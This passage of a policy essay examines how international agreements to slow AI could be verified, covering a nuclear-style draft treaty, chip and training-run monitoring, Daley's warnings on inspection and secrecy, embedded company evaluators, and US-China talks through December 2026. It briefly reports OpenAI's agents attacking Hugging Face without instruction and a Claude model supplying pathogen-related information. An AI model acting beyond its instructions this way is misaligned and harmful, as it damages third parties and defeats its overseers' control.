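The restrictions would cover research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on designing and manufacturing better AI chips. Officials would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research, but work on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. The proposal cites the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces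 it, even if that person doesn't work for the government.

No one can count ideas, so this half of the treaty would depend on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers. Barnett and his co-authors on the draft think that is workable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But Barnett also found that eight H100s would have been enough for half of the innovations he studied, and the draft would let anyone keep sixteen without monitoring. So even the strictest treaty modelled on nuclear control would have a large part that inspectors could verify no better than a ban on germ research.

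The authors also acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, that inspections could leak secrets, that the United States would give up its lead, and that governments could abuse the powers the treaty creates. A new kind of AI that needed far less compute could make the treaty ineffective.

One of their assumptions may already be out of date. In August 2025 they judged that running existing models could do little to advance superintelligence, so a treaty could concentrate on training. They wrote that if models became able to automate much of AI research, the treaty would also have to control how people ran them, which would take more invasive measures. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. If he is right, a treaty that checked only training would not stop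 people from using existing models to do the research it banned.

### Rules for conduct

Vaynman and Volpe, who expected AI to fall in the dead zone, suggested limits on how states use it instead. Their reasoning about inspections explains the appeal. If a state promises not to attack hospitals with AI agents, nobody has to inspect a data centre to detect a violation, because the hospital will notice the attack. Doing without inspections also removes the risk that inspectors will spy. The rule doesn't need rewriting when chips get faster or training gets cheaper.

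The United States and China already have one understanding of this type. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding doesn't require either side to reveal secrets, but neither can check whether the other is complying, and the first sign of a violation might be a nuclear launch.

The main drawback of such rules is that violations come to light only after the harm is done. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. UN inspectors confirmed within weeks that sarin had been used, but their mandate did not allow them to name the culprit. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under international pressure and declared a stockpile for destruction. Punishment may deter a government from repeating an attack it can survive. It offers little protection against the catastrophes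 the draft treaty is meant to prevent, since there might be nobody left to impose it.

AI also makes it harder to say who has broken a rule. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. If the victim had been a Chinese company, a rule against deliberate attacks would not clearly have covered it. To be useful, the rule would have to make governments responsible for their companies' carelessness, which would again require inspecting those companies.

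Intent is no easier to judge when a person gives the instructions. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton points out that someone's use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about what they want to do with it. When Anthropic looked for biological misuse of its models, it considered the science, such as whether the work involved a germ that could cause a pandemic, as well as the user's country, the institution's credibility and any attempt to hide an identity. In one case its model Claude still supplied information, partly because the research was explicitly about attenuating, or weakening, a germ. An international investigator would face the same uncertainty with less access to the user's records.

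Reporting and defence are easier to agree on than limits. States could exchange safety test results and warn each other about accidents, though many members of the Biological Weapons Convention have ignored a similar duty to report each year. A government can also repair software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stock medical supplies without knowing whether its rivals are keeping their promises. The paper proposing the draft treaty argues that this would probably not be enough, because some attacks, possibly including biological ones, will remain much cheaper than defending against them, and attackers may have the advantage for a time even where defenders eventually win. This is a good reason not to rely on defence alone, but defences would also be useful if a treaty failed.

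### Chips first, conduct later

Since inspectors can track chips better than weights, an agreement could change its methods as a model moves from training into use.

| Stage | What the parties could check | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Chip registers and declared sites | That nobody has hidden a cluster |
| During training | The size of declared runs, and tests of the partly trained model | That smaller runs are harmless |
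| After training, before release | How the developer guards its declared copies of the weights | That no other copies exist |
| In use or published | Incidents, harm and the state of defences | What private users intend |

The draft treaty already makes a similar concession. By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many were public. The treaty would let people go on using these models and limit only how much further training anyone may do. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also want to constrain both development and deployment, and they argue that outsiders could verify and audit the limits.

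Mixed designs focus mainly on the period before training ends, because publishing the weights is irreversible. The parties therefore need to respond quickly. Suppose analysts take 30 days to become suspicious of a hidden cluster and inspectors need another 14 to get in. If the cluster has 32,000 H100s, a 10^26 FLOP training run will be about half finished when the inspectors arrive. If it has 100,000, the run will have finished the day before anyone became suspicious, and the developer may have copied the weights elsewhere. Daley therefore wants continuous checks during training and a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious site. He also wants penalties that can increase in steps, such as closer inspection or loss of access to the other side's market.

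Checking that laboratories properly guard the weights of dangerous models may be the most awkward part. An inspector has to learn how the guards, networks and passwords work, which is also what a thief needs to know. Washington is very unlikely to let Chinese officials examine OpenAI's defences in that detail. Each government might certify its own laboratories instead, but then neither would have verified much about the other's.

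### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley thinks this conflict between checking and secrecy affects the whole of AI verification, and he gives three warnings about it.

First, evidence that a state is keeping its promise also reveals secrets. Suppose a device reports only whether a large training run is under way. Inspectors who read it every day would learn when each of a laboratory's runs starts and stops. Reading it every three months would reveal less, but a 90-day run could end before they noticed it. In Daley's own examples, a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory experiments, and a pattern of breakdowns could reveal how reliable a country's computing is.

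Second, the tools that help inspectors find violations also help spies. An analyst could combine chip reports with satellite pictures, electricity use, job advertisements and scientific papers. A government deciding whether to release a number therefore has to consider what else its rival knows.

Daley's third warning is that technical evidence cannot settle how much verification is enough. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. During the debates over a nuclear test ban, scientists knew that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, because it depended on the rock, the digging and the chance of gas escaping. Opponents of a ban assumed conditions that made cheating easier, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a country caught trying. Daley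 expects the same argument over how small a secret training run inspectors must be able to find.

The three problems make one another worse. A government that fears spying releases less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. AI can speed up this cycle because it improves the analysis and keeps changing what inspectors need to look for.

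Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability, which means the inspected country should be able to check for itself what the monitoring equipment collected, what the inspectors kept and whom they told. Engineers would test how much the equipment reveals when queried repeatedly, and the agreement would limit how long anyone could store the data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow tasks, but not across a whole inspection system facing a hostile state. The safeguards also couldn't stop a country's intelligence services from inferring information from other sources.

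He would have experts test alleged ways of cheating too. Both sides would accept the scenarios in advance, the experts would disclose their funding, and independent teams would repeat the tests. A panel that both sides trust would handle the sensitive cases and publish its conclusions but not the method. He also wants the two countries to test monitoring equipment together before their negotiating positions harden, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. Panda and McKeon also recommend doing the technical work while the politics still look hopeless, and propose an exchange between verification experts.

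Daley describes a plausible mechanism, but he doesn't measure how strong it is, and governments have overcome it before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty didn't enter into force for 16 years, largely because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, and two years later the governments ratified the treaty with stronger provisions for verification. Joint testing helped settle a dispute about a numerical threshold, which is encouraging for a limit on training compute. But a FLOP limit, unlike one in kilotons, could be useless after 16 years. The joint tests also took place while relations were improving quickly.

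### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's plan for slowing AI starts with outside evaluators instead of chips. He wants each leading company to give a team of evaluators, from organisations such as the testing group METR, ongoing access like that of employees. The team would check whether the company was following its safety practices and keeping its promises, report incidents, and examine both the company's finished models and how it trains them. Amodei considers this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable.

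Such evaluators could notice developments that don't appear in a chip register because they don't change the number of chips in the building. For example, a researcher might find a method that cuts the compute needed for a capability tenfold, or a company might set thousands of copies of its model to work on designing the next one. Someone who attends meetings and reads internal messages has a good chance of hearing about both.

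Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff, with mixed results. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it failed in 2023. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time. Evaluators at an AI company would similarly need someone with the power to act on what they report. They would be less independent than bank supervisors if the company could end their access at any time, so a voluntary arrangement is weakest when a finding would be damaging to the company.

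In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that embedded evaluators had started work with Anthropic. He proposed making them one of five elements of American legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and controls on the overall pace of progress. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic would gain if its competitors were legally required to take on a burden it had already accepted, but that doesn't make the evaluators less useful.

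The method is much less suited to an agreement with China. A Chinese evaluator with an employee's access to Anthropic would learn the training methods that American policy tries to keep from China, and an American evaluator at a Chinese laboratory would pose the same problem for China. Each country could appoint its own evaluators, but then it would be inspecting itself. Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when western European countries wanted to rely on Euratom, their own regional inspectorate, and the Soviet Union objected. Under the settlement they reached in 1973, the IAEA uses Euratom's findings but also makes independent checks. An AI agreement could likewise let foreign inspectors examine a sample of the evaluators' work, if someone could separate the evidence from the trade secrets. Evaluators at known laboratories also wouldn't reveal secret ones to a foreign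 government.

### What governments have agreed

As of early December 2026, no agreement limited how the United States or China trained AI. In February, the American delegation to an AI summit in India promoted "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI only lightly when they met in Beijing in May, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

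The United States and China went a little further in Washington in September. They agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity.

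An incident channel belongs with the biological approach. It could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and the Hugging Face case suggests such a mistake is possible. But it relies on governments to report their own failures, and the two sides announced no way to check the reports. A country that had lost control of a secret military model would have strong reasons not to report it.

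Three days after the summit ended, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's name for all AI). Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI company, xAI, signed it. The accord asks them to set up internal safety controls, a team to oversee those controls, outside audits and board reviews. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) notes that the accord does not legally compel the companies to act.

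In December the companies agreed that each would form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

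So neither the incident channel nor the accord had produced any verified limit on AI. The audits could become a modest form of verification if the auditors are independent and publish what they find, but they would check American companies against standards the companies set for themselves. None of the December commitments requires Nvidia to register its chips. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are closer to real inspection, but they cover only one company, which volunteered.

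Public pressure for more is growing. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. The official obstacle is partly timing. Mahmood reports that American policymakers want to extend their lead over China by as much as two years before negotiating, in the hope that China will then accept worse terms. He adds that past treaties on strategic weapons were made either between equals or after the weaker side had concluded that it could not win.

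Waiting would also make a later agreement harder to verify. If the compute required falls threefold each year, a training run that now takes 32,000 H100s would take about 3,600 in two years. Export controls meanwhile give China more reason to build a chip industry that foreign inspectors have never seen, and they make smuggling more profitable. Amodei wants both coordination with China and firm export controls. Paxton warns that China may see its exclusion from such a powerful technology as a threat, whatever Washington says about its intentions.
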